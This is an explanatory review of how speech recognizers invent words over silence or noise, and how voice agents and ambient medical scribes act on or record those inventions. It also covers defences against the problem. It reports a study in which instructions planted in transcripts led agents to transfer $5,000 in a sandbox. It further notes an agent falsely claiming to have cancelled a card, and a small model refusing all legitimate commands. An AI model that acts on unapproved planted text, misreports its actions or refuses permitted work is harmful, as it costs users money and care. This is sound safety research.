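The mildest unwarranted action is to reply when the user has said nothing. For example, the recognizer writes "Thank you" during a pause, and the assistant says "You're welcome!" while the user is still thinking. Zolkepli found Whisper transcribing silence as a lone full stop, and even that may get a reply if the software doesn't filter it out.

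The closest measurement of needless replies comes from audio language models. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania et al., 2026) tested models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on 278 customer-service tasks with simulated callers. Some callers coughed, said "mm-hmm" while the agent was talking, or spoke to someone else in the room. OpenAI's model correctly ignored these sounds 6% of the time, Google's 54% and xAI's 57%. In one call, the caller said "Give me a moment" to someone else, and Google's model replied "Sure, take your time."

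These scores average the results for coughs, murmurs and side remarks. Side remarks contain real words, so we can't tell from the averages how often a model answers a sound with no words in it. The scores still suggest a trade-off between ignoring these sounds and responding to callers. OpenAI's model, which ignored almost nothing, scored 100% for answering callers and giving way when they interrupted, while Google's scored 69%.

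### False confirmations and ended calls

The same invented words can do more harm after a question. "Thank you" is harmless after a weather report, but after "Is there anything else I can help with?" it sounds like a goodbye, so the voice agent that Aman's team built could hang up on a caller when someone nearby coughed. Most callers can ring back, but one who waited an hour in a queue has lost that time. A false "Yes" like the one on the medical booking line can keep another patient from getting an appointment until someone notices the mistake and cancels the booking.

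Audio language models can make similar mistakes. *MECAT* (2025), a benchmark for how well models describe sounds, compares their descriptions of two silent clips. Qwen2.5-Omni described someone saying "I'm going to go ahead and do that" in one clip. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly found no speech in either clip, but the newer Gemini 3 Pro described a "dramatic monologue" in one of them. Two clips are too few to estimate how often this error happens.

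To measure false confirmations, researchers would need simulated users who sometimes say nothing when the assistant asks a question. *MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close, since it tests language models on deliberately damaged transcripts of simulated calls. Of the 53 cases of damage it lists, ten garble a word, 43 split the caller's sentence into several messages, and none adds a message the caller never sent. Its software also rejects empty turns from the simulated caller, so the caller can't respond to a question with silence.

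### A payment that nobody approved

Suppose a user asks a voice assistant to pay her plumber £200. The assistant finds the plumber's details and asks, "Shall I send it?" The user is still comparing the amount with the invoice and says nothing, but her chair creaks. Each part of this made-up example behaves as it ordinarily would.

| Part | What it does | Did it work as designed? |
|---|---|---|
| Voice activity detector | Marks the creak as speech | Yes, if developers loosened it to catch one-word answers |
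| Endpointing rule | Detects no further sound and closes the user's turn | Yes |
| Recognizer's decoder | Writes "Okay." | No, the correct transcript is empty |
| Whisper's skip rule | Keeps the text because its average log-probability is high | Yes |
| Assistant's software | Files "Okay." as the user's message | Yes |
| Language model | Treats "Okay." as the answer to its question and writes the tool call | Yes |
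| Payment software | Checks the account, the payee and the limit, then sends the money | Yes |
| Synthesizer | Reads out "Done, I've sent £200." | Yes |

The only errors were the detector's false alarm and the decoder's wrong output, which every later part handled correctly. The message contained no sign of an error that the language model could detect, because people often answer such a question with one word. The user first learned of the mistake when she heard "Done", after the money had gone.

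The question made the payment possible because it made a one-word message enough to move money. Without the question, "Okay." would probably have led to a needless reply at worst. Developers add such questions to prevent mistakes, and a question that repeats the amount can reveal a misheard number.

How often this would happen depends largely on how the model treats "Thank you". In the tests by Barański and colleagues, Whisper wrote words for 40.3% of files without speech: "okay" in 0.9% of those cases and "thank you" in 24.8%. Suppose a service asks "Shall I send it?" a million times a day, and in 1% of cases the user stays silent while a noise gets past the voice activity detector. That gives 10,000 clips without speech:

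$$10{,}000 \times 0.403 \times 0.009 \approx 36 \ \text{("okay")} \qquad 10{,}000 \times 0.403 \times 0.248 \approx 1{,}000 \ \text{("thank you")}$$

If the model accepted "okay" but not "thank you", the service would send about 36 unapproved payments a day. If it accepted both, it would send more than a thousand. Some people say "thank you" to mean "yes, please", but the phrase isn't a clear answer, so a careful model would repeat the question. The 1% is a guess, and the test files weren't recordings of people hesitating over a payment, so the real numbers could be very different.

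A safety check that relies on the transcript would miss these payments. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) defines a score as the share of irreversible actions that an agent carried out only after "explicit user confirmation". If the scorer has only the transcript, an invented "Okay." counts as confirmation, and the assistant in the example gets a perfect score.

The user may also have trouble undoing the payment. Meyer and colleagues found at least 27 cases in which an agent's statements didn't match its actions. One agent told a caller that it had cancelled a pending replacement card and ordered a new one, but it had only ordered the new one. If the assistant says it has cancelled the payment, the user should therefore still check her account.

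### An instruction placed in the transcript

The closest direct evidence comes from *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, October 2026), a study at Imperial College London. The researchers arranged for transcripts to contain an instruction to transfer 5,000 dollars, which the speaker had never said. They gave these transcripts to GPT-4o and three Claude models, which could use a simulated bank's tools. A program then checked whether the transfer had gone through.

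According to the paper's abstract, the agents carried out the instruction in up to 87.5% of cases. The detailed results are averages over three repetitions. With transcripts from a version of Whisper, the rate was 47.9% for Claude Haiku, 57.3% for GPT-4o, 70.8% for Claude Sonnet and 82.3% for Claude Opus. With transcripts from another speech model, GPT-4o's rate rose to 94.8%. Its 57.3% figure is unreliable because the result varied widely between repetitions.

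The larger Claude models made the transfer more often than the smallest one, Haiku. This would make sense if the models treated the transfer as an ordinary task, since larger models are usually better at completing tasks. In runs without a transfer, the agent may have asked a question or failed to use the tools correctly rather than refused.

These figures aren't a rate for natural inventions, because the researchers chose an instruction complete enough for an agent to act on, whereas most natural inventions over silence are only a word or two. They also counted only transcripts that already contained the instruction, so the results don't show how often a recognizer would invent one. The agents worked in a sandbox, where no real money could move, and received the transcript as the user's main request.

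An unexplained demand for 5,000 dollars might make a model suspicious, but an invented "Okay." could be more dangerous because it fits the conversation when it follows a question about the plumber's bill. But it can have an effect only if the assistant has already prepared an action and asked about it. Researchers could test this by comparing conversations where the question goes unanswered with conversations where an invented "Okay." or "Thank you." follows it.

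### Misheard and ambiguous commands

There is more evidence on how agents handle words that somebody did say. The benchmark *From Intent to Action* (Afroze, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether language models can decide when a car should carry out a voice command. Each of the 202 scenarios includes a command, the speaker's role, the state of the car and the available tools. The model picks one of seven decisions, such as executing the command, refusing it or asking the speaker to clarify. If a passenger in a parked car says "Unlock all doors", for example, the model should ask for confirmation.

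| Model | Executed a command wrongly | Failed to ask for clarification |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.2% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.9% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1.2% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.7% | 45% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.7% | 70% |

The first column covers 161 scenarios in which the model shouldn't have executed the command, so the rates for GPT-4o and the Gemini models amount to only two or three errors each. The second column covers 20 scenarios, so one error changes the rate by five percentage points.

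The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, had a fairly low rate of wrongful execution partly because it refused 41.5% of the commands it should have carried out. When the researchers replaced their detailed rules with general safety guidance, it wrongly executed nothing but also refused all 41 legitimate commands. General warnings to be careful can therefore make a weak model useless without making it better at telling good commands from bad ones.

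This benchmark concerns authorization and ambiguity, not invented speech. Afroze and colleagues assume that the transcript is accurate, so someone actually spoke every command. If a recognizer invented "Set the temperature to 72 degrees" while the driver of a parked car was silent, the correct decision under the benchmark's rules would still be to execute the command.

*τ-Voice*, from March 2026, concerns misheard speech and turn-taking. The three voice models it tested completed 31% to 51% of the tasks in clear audio, and 26% to 38% with background noise, varied accents and interruptions. GPT-5 completed 85% when it received the tasks as text. Noise accounted for only a small part of the drop. On retail tasks, adding noise alone lowered the average from 55% to 51%.

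Ray and colleagues also had two people examine 91 failed calls. They attributed 26 to mishearing by the agent and 29 to faulty reasoning. Mishearing did the most damage when the agent had to take down a name or email address, because the agent couldn't do anything else until it had identified the caller. The models process audio directly, so these results don't show how a cascade would respond to an invented message.

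In *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, Wang, Su and Xiong (2026) tested the effect of misheard words in a cascade under more controlled conditions. They made one small edit at a time to the transcripts of 210 spoken requests, gave the edited transcripts to a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and measured how much each kind of edit lowered the share of correct actions.

| Edited word | Drop in correct actions |
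|---|---|
| Negation, such as "not" | 25.7 points |
| Number, such as 32 instead of 22 | 21.9 points |
| Name | 17.1 points |
| Function word, such as "a" instead of "the" | 2.9 points |

In nearly half of the cases where an edit turned a correct action into a wrong one, the model still chose the right tool but gave it a wrong value. Other software may accept such a call, since 32 degrees is as valid a setting as 22. Wang and colleagues altered real requests, but a recognizer that adds invented words to the end of a request could have the same effect. If a user asks to pay £20 and the recognizer adds "make it two hundred", a call to pay £200 will still be well formed.

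A model should usually not call a tool in response to an invented turn, but voice models are weak at recognizing when no tool is needed, even when someone is speaking. In *From Text to Voice* (2026), GPT-Realtime-1.5 made the right decision on 85.2% of requests that needed a tool, but only 73.1% of those that didn't. For the open model Qwen3-Omni, the figures were 92.7% and 43.9%. A model that calls tools too readily in response to real speech would probably do the same with invented text.

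### Starting tools before the user has finished

A web search or database lookup can take several seconds, and users notice the delay. So researchers have proposed starting tools based on a partial transcript, while the user is still speaking.

*Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent Through Speculative Execution* (Jung, Park and colleagues, October 2026) describes such a system for a phone. A simple program checks the partial transcript after the first six words, after every five more, and whenever the speaker pauses for more than 300 milliseconds. If part of the text looks like a question for a search engine, the program starts the search. The median wait between the end of the user's speech and the assistant's first sound fell from 5.79 to 4.60 seconds.

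*Heartbeat Thinking* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proposed a more ambitious system in the same month. Every half second, a language model receives the latest partial transcript and can call a tool. On a benchmark of hesitant speech, the first correct tool call began an average of 4.37 seconds before the user stopped talking, compared with 2.45 to 3.52 seconds afterward in ordinary cascades.

Invented text has more chances to cause an action when the language model starts before the transcript is final. A streaming recognizer revises its transcript as more audio arrives, so it may write an invented phrase and delete it a second later. In an ordinary cascade, the deleted phrase does no harm because the language model receives only the final version. If the model starts early, the phrase may already have triggered a tool. During a ten-second request, Zhang and colleagues' system could act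 on up to 20 partial transcripts instead of one final one.

Pauses are a particular concern because the program that Jung and colleagues wrote checks the transcript at each pause, when a recognizer like Whisper is prone to inventing words. Their own recognizer, a Conformer model, may do this less often.

The harm depends on what the tools can do. Jung and colleagues let only tools that read information start early. An invented question could waste a search and send words the user never said to an outside company, but it couldn't change an alarm or a calendar. They also tested 24 difficult requests, in which speakers corrected themselves, changed the subject or revealed late what they wanted. The program started 21 searches, and the assistant needed none of the results.

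In *Speculative Interaction Agents*, Hooper, Kang and colleagues (2026) sort tools by hand into those that only read information and those that change something. The model can prepare a call to the second, riskier kind early, but can't execute it until the final text has arrived and the model has finished revising its plan. *Voice-Light* (2026) has a similar rule for spoken replies. The system prepares a reply during a short pause, but discards it if any word changes in the final transcript.

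These rules stop actions based on words that the recognizer later deletes. They wouldn't have stopped the payment to the plumber, because "Okay." was the entire final transcript. A transcript becomes final when the recognizer stops revising it, whether or not anyone spoke.

Even a tool that only reads information can lead to a wrong answer. In 4.0% of the benchmark recordings, the system that Zhang and colleagues tested called its tools correctly but based its answer on wrong or outdated results. The system checks early results against the full request, but evidently misses some of these errors. Suppose a recognizer briefly writes "to Boston" during a pause, and the assistant looks up flights there. If the recognizer then deletes the words but the assistant still uses the results, the user will hear about flights to a city that isn't in the final transcript. A developer would also need the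 partial transcripts to find the cause.

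## When a language model writes records from invented text

Many doctors now use an ambient scribe, software that records a consultation and drafts the medical note. A recognizer transcribes the conversation, a language model turns the transcript into a note, and the doctor reviews and signs it. Products that write meeting minutes or summarize interviews work similarly. The language model writes a record instead of making a tool call, so an invented sentence can do harm long after the conversation ends.

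Cardiologists at OLVG, an Amsterdam hospital, use a scribe from Epic, a medical-records software company. Meijer and de Jong (2026) report in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* that the scribe turned "nebivolol", a heart drug, into the Dutch for "patient reports no fun" ("lol" is Dutch for "fun"). The recognizer probably misheard the name, and the language model then seems to have phrased the result as a symptom. This error was absurd enough to notice, but an invented sentence about a common illness would look like any other line in the note.

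### How a summary hides an invented sentence

Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, give an example from a simulated consultation about an aching ankle. When they added background noise to the recording, the transcript continued: "Have you noticed blood in your stool at all? I take Metformin." Metformin is a diabetes drug. Someone reading the transcript might be suspicious, because the subject changes suddenly and nobody answers the question. A language model can remove these signs as it writes the note:

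1. It selects what seems medically relevant. It will probably drop a stray "Thank you for watching!" but keep the name of a drug.
2. It sorts the rest under headings. Metformin moves from the middle of a conversation about an ankle to the medication list, where a drug name looks normal.
3. It merges repetitions. If the recognizer wrote "I take Metformin" five times during a long pause, the list still has one entry.
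4. It rewrites speech as fact. "I take Metformin" becomes "Patient takes metformin", without the time or the original wording.
5. It may add something that usually goes with the fact. If the model puts "type 2 diabetes" in the medical history, the two entries seem to confirm each other.

All but the last of these steps are part of writing a good note. The same thing can happen in an interview summary. Whisper's invented line about commanding inmates was obviously out of place in the transcript, but a summary could turn it into a former job in a prison.

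Summarizing can also remove inventions. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two commercial scribes on staged consultations in which an interpreter made scripted mistakes. The scribes carried half of the mistakes into their notes, but only 25% of the interpreter's additions. The interpreter spoke those additions aloud, so the result is only indirect evidence about invented text. A junior doctor quoted in *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation* was surprised that a loud pager had added nothing to the note. Inventions that sound medical are probably the most likely to survive, and they are also the hardest to spot.

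### The Associated Press investigation

In October 2024, Burke and Schellmann reported for the Associated Press that hospitals were using Whisper to document patient visits, although OpenAI had warned against using it in "high-risk domains". Nabla had trained a version of Whisper further on medical language and built a scribe on it. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using the tool, which had transcribed an estimated 7 million visits.

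The reporters interviewed more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers about Whisper. A University of Michigan researcher studying public meetings found invented text in eight of every ten transcripts he inspected, before he tried to improve the model. An engineer found it in about half of more than 100 hours of transcripts, and a developer found it in nearly all of 26,000 transcripts. The invented text included a nonexistent drug, "hyperactivated antibiotics".

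The article doesn't explain how these people checked their transcripts. But their figures are compatible with the 1.2% rate that Koenecke and colleagues found for single sentences, because the risk adds up over a long recording. At that rate, a transcript of 134 sentences would have roughly an 80% chance of containing invented text, and most public meetings are longer than that.

None of these accounts concerned Nabla's tool, and the article didn't report an invented sentence in any patient's note. Nabla's extra training may also have changed how often the recognizer invented text. Outsiders couldn't check, because the tool erased the original audio for what Nabla's chief technology officer called "data safety reasons". William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected that errors can't be caught without the original audio.

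Nabla replied that no model is perfect and that it was working on the problem. It required clinicians to quickly edit and approve each note, but said the requirement could change. OpenAI said it was continually studying how to reduce hallucinations and used feedback such as the researchers' findings in model updates.

### Ontario's audit

Governments have since begun to pay for scribes and set rules for them. A C.D. Howe Institute (2026) communiqué describes a Canadian programme to give up to 10,000 primary care clinicians a free one-year scribe licence. In April 2025, NHS England told health organizations to use only scribes registered as medical devices.

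The most detailed public assessment of a government's choice of scribes is the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, had approved 20 vendors. During the selection, it had sent every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals had assessed the notes the vendors returned. The auditor then reviewed the medical professionals' comments.

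| Problem in the notes | Systems, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Invented information, such as "no masses found" when nobody had discussed it | 9 |
| A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Missing details about the patient's mental health in at least one test | 17 |
| Missing details about the patient's mental health in both tests | 6 |

These are counts of systems, not notes, so if nine systems invented information in one or both tests, between 9 and 18 of the 40 notes contained invented information. Two recordings are too few to estimate how often any one product fails.

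The results may be too favourable, because vendors produced the notes offline and could have run a recording several times and submitted the best version. They did have to attest that they hadn't edited the notes. Accuracy counted for 4% of a vendor's score, while having a presence in Ontario counted for 30%, and a vendor could score zero for accuracy and still be approved. Supply Ontario rejected the auditor's advice to give accuracy more weight, but agreed to set minimum scores in future.

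In the heading for these findings, the auditor wrote that the systems "inaccurately transcribed" the conversations, but the evaluators judged finished notes. A recognizer could have produced "No masses found" during a silent examination, or a language model could have filled in a normal result. The audit also doesn't name the recognizers, so it isn't evidence about Whisper in particular.

### Which model made the error

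To find the source of an error, an investigator has to compare the note with the transcript and the transcript with the audio.

| In the audio | In the transcript | In the note | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | The recognizer invented it and the language model kept it |
| No | Yes | No | The recognizer invented it and the language model dropped it |
| No | No | Yes | The language model invented it |
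| Yes | No | No | The recognizer missed it |
| Yes | Yes | No | The language model left it out |

Language models make many errors even when no speech recognizer is involved. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and used other language models to look for errors in the 565 notes. They confirmed at least one failure in 31.3% of the notes, though this rate depends heavily on how strict the review is. One scribe worked from written transcripts instead of audio, and 21.3% of its notes contained a failure. Its most common failure was leaving out the doctor's diagnosis.

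The other two scribes received audio, and 40.4% and 42.3% of their notes contained failures. Their recognizers may not explain the difference, because the products differ in other ways too, and the researchers warn against ranking them. In one recording of a patient with chest pain, the answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, yet the note listed an aspirin allergy. That could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. When a patient's name was inaudible, another note called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. The recognizers may have turned unclear sounds into words, or the language models may have filled the gaps. Finding out would require the products' internal transcripts.

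*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a larger evaluation of notes written by language models. Clinicians found that 1.47% of 12,999 sentences had no basis in the source, and judged 44% of these serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment, which is about one in every 155 sentences overall. If the source was a transcript, though, the clinicians would have counted a sentence as correct even when it repeated something the speech recognizer had invented.

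Nolan and Burke studied the transcription step in *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* (2026), a peer-reviewed paper. They compared transcripts from Google's NotebookLM with 12 simulated consultations, which averaged 2,226 words. The average transcript had 51 missing words, 22 wrong words and 9 added words, so most errors were omissions rather than invented text. About 19 errors per consultation changed the meaning. All 12 consultations used the same medical case, so the figures may not apply to others.

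Jiang and colleagues measured how recognizer errors affect the notes a language model writes from transcripts. They used Whisper large-v3 to transcribe 272 simulated consultations with and without added noise. The same language model then wrote notes from all the transcripts with the same settings, so any additional errors in the notes from noisy audio must have started with the recognizer. Mild, steady noise raised the word error rate from 16.5% to only 17.3%, but doubled the share of notes that another language model judged unsafe, from 13.6% to 27.2%.

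Invented text probably doesn't explain this increase. The rate of added words fell slightly, from 2.99% to 2.48%, so most of the extra harm must have come from misheard or missing words, such as a dropped "not". Added words became much more common when the noise was other people talking, but Whisper may have been transcribing what those people said. None of these studies counts how many false statements in notes began as invented text in the transcript.

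### Tracing a statement back to the audio

A reviewer who has only the transcript can catch what the language model invented, but not what the recognizer invented. If the recognizer invented "I take Metformin", the transcript will seem to confirm a note that says the patient takes Metformin.

Automatic checks against the transcript also miss invented sentences, because the language model can quote them word for word. Jiang and colleagues tested a system in which the model had to quote the transcript for important statements, and a program discarded any quote that didn't match exactly. At the highest level of steady noise, this reduced the share of unsafe notes from 40.4% to 33.5%.

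Doctors can catch text the recognizer invented by checking the audio, and timestamps make this practical. Listening to a whole recording takes as long as the consultation did, but if each statement in the note links to the right ten seconds of audio, a doctor could check 20 statements in a little over three minutes. Silence would mean the recognizer invented the words, and different words would mean it misheard. If the audio and the transcript match but neither supports the note, the language model made the error or linked to the wrong passage.

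The doctor would also hear who was speaking. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, warns that a scribe can turn a doctor's question into something the patient reported. Timestamps are less useful for omissions, because a missing statement has no link to click. The software could help by highlighting speech that no statement in the note refers to.

There are good reasons not to keep recordings forever. They often contain information about relatives who never agreed to the recording, and Kuhn points out that they can become relevant in lawsuits. OLVG deletes its recordings after a week. That is long enough to check a doubtful line before signing, but an error found at the next appointment, perhaps months later, can no longer be traced.

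### Where human review fails

Stephen Crawford, the Ontario minister responsible, said in response to the audit that practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026). But the auditor found that doctors didn't have to confirm in the software that they had checked a note. Supply Ontario has agreed to look into whether it can require this. A confirmation would show who accepted the note, but not how carefully they read it.

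*For the record*, a review of research on scribes, cites a study in which human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Doctors are probably best at catching errors about things they did themselves, such as prescribing a drug. They are less likely to remember whether the patient mentioned a minor symptom, especially if they check the note at the end of a long day.

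Errors are harder to notice in well-written text. *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* contrasts an obvious error, a tooth described as "measly angulated", with one that replaces "upper right canine" with "upper left canine". The second reads normally but could lead a dentist to treat the wrong tooth. Meijer and de Jong usually sign junior doctors' notes after a quick scan, but found this unsafe with their scribe's notes because its mistakes were so unexpected. They recommend reading every line.

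It is unclear how many errors doctors catch in everyday use. According to *From authoring to editing*, published studies of scribes in use mostly measure time and workload. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians rated 356 notes for problems such as hallucinations, but a doctor who overlooks an invention in a note will also leave it out of the rating. Researchers could get a better answer by adding known inventions to draft notes from simulated consultations and counting how many the doctors remove.

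Invented text is even harder to catch once a doctor has signed the note. Sorin and Klang point out in *AI Scribe Safety* (2026) that other clinicians copy and summarize signed notes, and that other AI tools use them as input. The next doctor didn't hear the conversation, so they can't check the note against their own memory. People who missed a meeting are in the same position when they read its minutes. Epic's scribe also draws on the patient's chart when it drafts a note, so a false entry for metformin could reappear in the note from the next visit even if nobody mentions the drug.

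## Stopping invented text before it reaches the language model

Most defences against invented text make the recognizer write less, so they also risk deleting things people really said. Tests on silent recordings can't reveal this loss, because a recognizer that never wrote anything would get a perfect score on them. A developer therefore needs to know both how often words still appear when nobody speaks and how much real speech disappears. Researchers usually check for lost speech with LibriSpeech, which consists of fluent audiobook readings, although few people talk to a voice assistant that way.

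### Voice activity detection

A voice activity detector (VAD) scores each short slice of audio for how likely it is to contain speech, and the software passes slices that score above a threshold to the recognizer. If no slice passes, the recognizer doesn't run, so it produces no invented text.

Barański and colleagues compared two free detectors, WebRTC and Silero. As in their earlier experiment, they added noise to spoken clips, but this time they cut out whatever the detector marked as non-speech before Whisper transcribed the rest. They also tested one of Whisper's own settings and a filter that deletes loops and known invented phrases from the finished transcript.

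| Defence | Transcripts with detected inventions | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 104.8% |
| Whisper's hallucination silence threshold, set to 20 seconds | 14.6% | 39.8% |
| WebRTC | 12.5% | 68.3% |
| Silero | 0.2% | 8.0% |
| Phrase filter | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| Silero and phrase filter | 0.0% | 6.5% |

The WebRTC detector left more than half of the detected inventions in place, while the Silero detector removed about 99% of them. The phrase filter's 0.0% result is partly circular, because the researchers detected inventions with the same list of phrases that the filter deletes. Silero does better on word error rate, which is a fairer comparison.

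Silero seems much weaker in another test. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) cites an accuracy of only 61% on ESC-50, a collection of everyday sounds, so nearly 40% of pure noise clips could get through. Both results may be right, because a detector that passes half a second of a 20-second noise has misjudged the clip but still removed almost all of the noise. That is good enough for a long recording, but in a voice assistant half a second of noise can start a user turn, and Whisper often invents words over very short clips.

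Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala tested WhisperX, a version of Whisper that first runs a voice activity detector (VAD) on the audio. Across three collections of non-speech audio, it produced text for an average of 5.2% of clips, compared with 47.2% for plain Whisper large-v3. It rejected none of the speech recordings from LibriSpeech and made fewer errors on them than plain Whisper did.

### Quiet and halting speakers

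Voice activity detectors (VADs) make more mistakes with people whose speech is weak or unusual. *Learnings from curating a trustworthy, well-annotated, and useful dataset* (2024) reports that a cloud-based detector marked about 8,000 of 825,000 recordings of disordered speech as containing no speech. Speech-language pathologists listened to 596 of these and heard speech in 47.7%.

If that sample was typical, the detector wrongly rejected about 3,800 recordings, or just under half a percent of the total. Mistaken rejections were most common among speakers with certain conditions, including multiple sclerosis and vocal cord paralysis, so some users would probably lose far more than half a percent of what they say.

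*Audio Preprocessing Effects on Stuttering Detection* (2026) points out that a VAD may label a silent block as non-speech. A silent block is a form of stuttering in which the speaker gets stuck and makes no sound. Cutting the block could improve the transcript, because Whisper would have no gap to fill with invented words. But the endpointing rule may treat the block as the end of the turn and send an incomplete request to the language model.

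A detector can also cut off a soft word next to a pause. If a user says "Don't", gets stuck, and then says "call her", losing the first word reverses the request. A lower threshold would keep more soft words, but also more noise.

### Retraining a few attention heads

Since some noise will always get past a VAD, researchers have also tried to make Whisper itself produce less text from noise. Each layer of Whisper large-v3's decoder has 20 self-attention heads, small units that determine how much each earlier token affects the next one. Wang and colleagues switched off one head at a time, apparently the one with the same number in every layer, and ran the model on the city sounds in UrbanSound8K.

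With all attention heads on, Whisper produced text for 99.97% of the clips. Turning off heads 1, 6 and 11 cut that to 24.1% but raised its word error rate on LibriSpeech from 2.1% to 3.6%. Turning off head 0 as well raised the error rate to 15.9% without further reducing the share of clips for which Whisper produced text.

The researchers then switched all the heads back on and retrained only heads 1, 6 and 11, using 105 hours of non-speech audio paired with empty transcripts. After five passes through this data, the model produced text for 15.5% of the city sounds, and its error rate on LibriSpeech was 2.2%. The number of outputs longer than five tokens fell from 742 to 91. This drop matters more for an assistant than the overall rate, because more than half of the original outputs were just the word "so".

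Retraining the whole decoder in the same way produced the useless recognizer from the start of this section. It output text for only 0.01% of the noise clips, but its word error rate on real speech was 100%.

"Three heads" is slightly misleading, because the researchers retrained three heads in each of the decoder's 32 layers, or 96 of 640 heads in total. Heads with the same number in different layers have no particular connection, so a search through individual heads might find a smaller set that works as well.

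The bigger gap in the evidence is that LibriSpeech contains long sentences, not isolated phrases like "thank you". Training a model only on empty transcripts could make it drop short phrases while barely changing its LibriSpeech score. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala found no public copy of the retrained model, so they couldn't test it themselves.

### Projecting away from invention

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala leave Whisper's weights alone and change the decoder's internal state while it runs. The speech and non-speech probe by Glazer and colleagues suggests why this could work. The method has four steps:

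1. Run Whisper on 1,200 clips of everyday sounds and separate the clips on which it invents text from those it correctly leaves empty.
2. Subtract the decoder states of the two groups and find the few directions in which they differ most. For large-v3 the researchers kept four directions, at layer 28 of 32.
3. Transcribe each new clip normally. If the no-speech probability is at least 0.05, transcribe the clip again and remove those directions from the decoder's state.
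4. Discard the text if the no-speech probability is now above 0.6.

The removal in step 3 is a projection. If $h$ is the decoder's state and the rows of $B$ are the chosen directions, the new state is

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(hB^{\top})B$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the state's entire component along those directions. The projection tends to raise the no-speech probability on noise, so Whisper's built-in threshold filters out more invented text.

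The condition in step 3 is there to protect real speech. The researchers also tried an "always-on" version that applies the projection to every clip.

| Whisper large-v3 | Words on everyday sounds | Words on city sounds | Clear speech rejected | Word error rate on clear speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 44.3% | 76.1% | 0.04% | 4.1% |
| Always-on projection | 1.5% | 0.9% | 10.5% | 13.0% |
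| Projection only when silence seems possible | 8.4% | 2.7% | 2.9% | 6.2% |

The table leaves out the paper's third collection, FSD50K, because its numbers for the unmodified model look wrong. Lowering the no-speech threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 should discard more text, but the reported rate of invention goes up slightly.

A voice assistant receives far more speech than noise, so rejecting even 2.9% of speech matters. In the earlier example of 1,000 clips, 20 contain only noise. At the rates in the table, the conditional projection prevents between 7 and 15 invented messages. It also deletes 28 of the 980 real messages, or 14 at the lower rejection rate that the researchers measured on LibriSpeech's harder recordings.

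That may still be a good trade for a banking assistant. A user whose message disappears will usually repeat it, whereas an invented "Okay." can cause the assistant to send money. Losing so many real requests would be a poor trade for an assistant that plays music.

On this evidence, a VAD is the better first choice. WhisperX rejected no speech and invented text almost as rarely as the conditional projection, which averaged 4.1% over the three collections. But LibriSpeech is easy for a VAD, and the researchers didn't combine the two methods or compare them on weak or halting speech.

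Aparin and colleagues intervene earlier, in the encoder. They use a sparse autoencoder, a model that breaks the encoder's state into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They then weaken the features associated with invented text and strengthen those associated with correctly producing no text. On their non-speech test set, this reduced the rate of invented text from 86.9% to 27.3% for Whisper large-v3 and from 72.6% to 14.1% for Whisper small.

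### Training on audio without speech

Developers can also add non-speech audio with empty transcripts to the recognizer's training data, as NVIDIA did for Canary-1B-v2 and the Malaysian company Mesolitica did for its versions of Whisper. In Zolkepli's September 2026 benchmark, one of Mesolitica's models invented text least often by far. It produced words for 9.3% of everyday sounds, compared with 89.9% for the unmodified Whisper large-v3.

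Zolkepli also tested whether the models could still transcribe the stock phrases when the audio contained them. The test has 6,267 clips of synthetic speech in 83 languages, with phrases such as "thank you for watching". Mesolitica's model recovered 41.1% of them, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. It also wrote nothing for 58% of the clips in which a speaker repeated a word or phrase.

The comparison doesn't quite establish Zolkepli's conclusion that the model learned to avoid writing text instead of learning to recognize silence. Mesolitica trained the model mainly for Malay, and 92% of the synthetic clips are in languages other than English, so the model may have failed on many of them because it could no longer transcribe their languages. Also, the fair baseline is large-v3-turbo, from which Mesolitica built the model, though at 68.0% it does nearly as well as large-v3.

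Zolkepli's own training experiment, with 33 pairs of models trained from large-v3, is better evidence. One model in each pair was trained on a mixture of real speech and non-speech audio. The other was also trained on 22,845 synthetic clips in which a voice actually speaks the stock phrases. A model can do well on the first mixture by making all text less likely, since 77% of the correct transcripts are empty. With the spoken phrases added, it has to use the audio to determine whether "thank you for watching" is right.

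Adding the phrases raised recovery in 32 of the 33 pairs and reduced invented words on real voice-free recordings in 31. The table shows three of the pairs. Most of the models, including those in the table, used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The size of these matrices depends on a number called the rank.

| Model | Words on voice-free recordings | Spoken phrases recovered | English word error rate | Character error rate, 58 languages |
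|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified large-v3 | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% | 30.5% |
| Rank 16, without spoken phrases | 97.9% | 58.5% | 3.6% | 53.7% |
| Rank 16, with spoken phrases | 61.1% | 81.0% | 3.5% | 38.5% |
| Rank 64, without spoken phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% | 68.0% |
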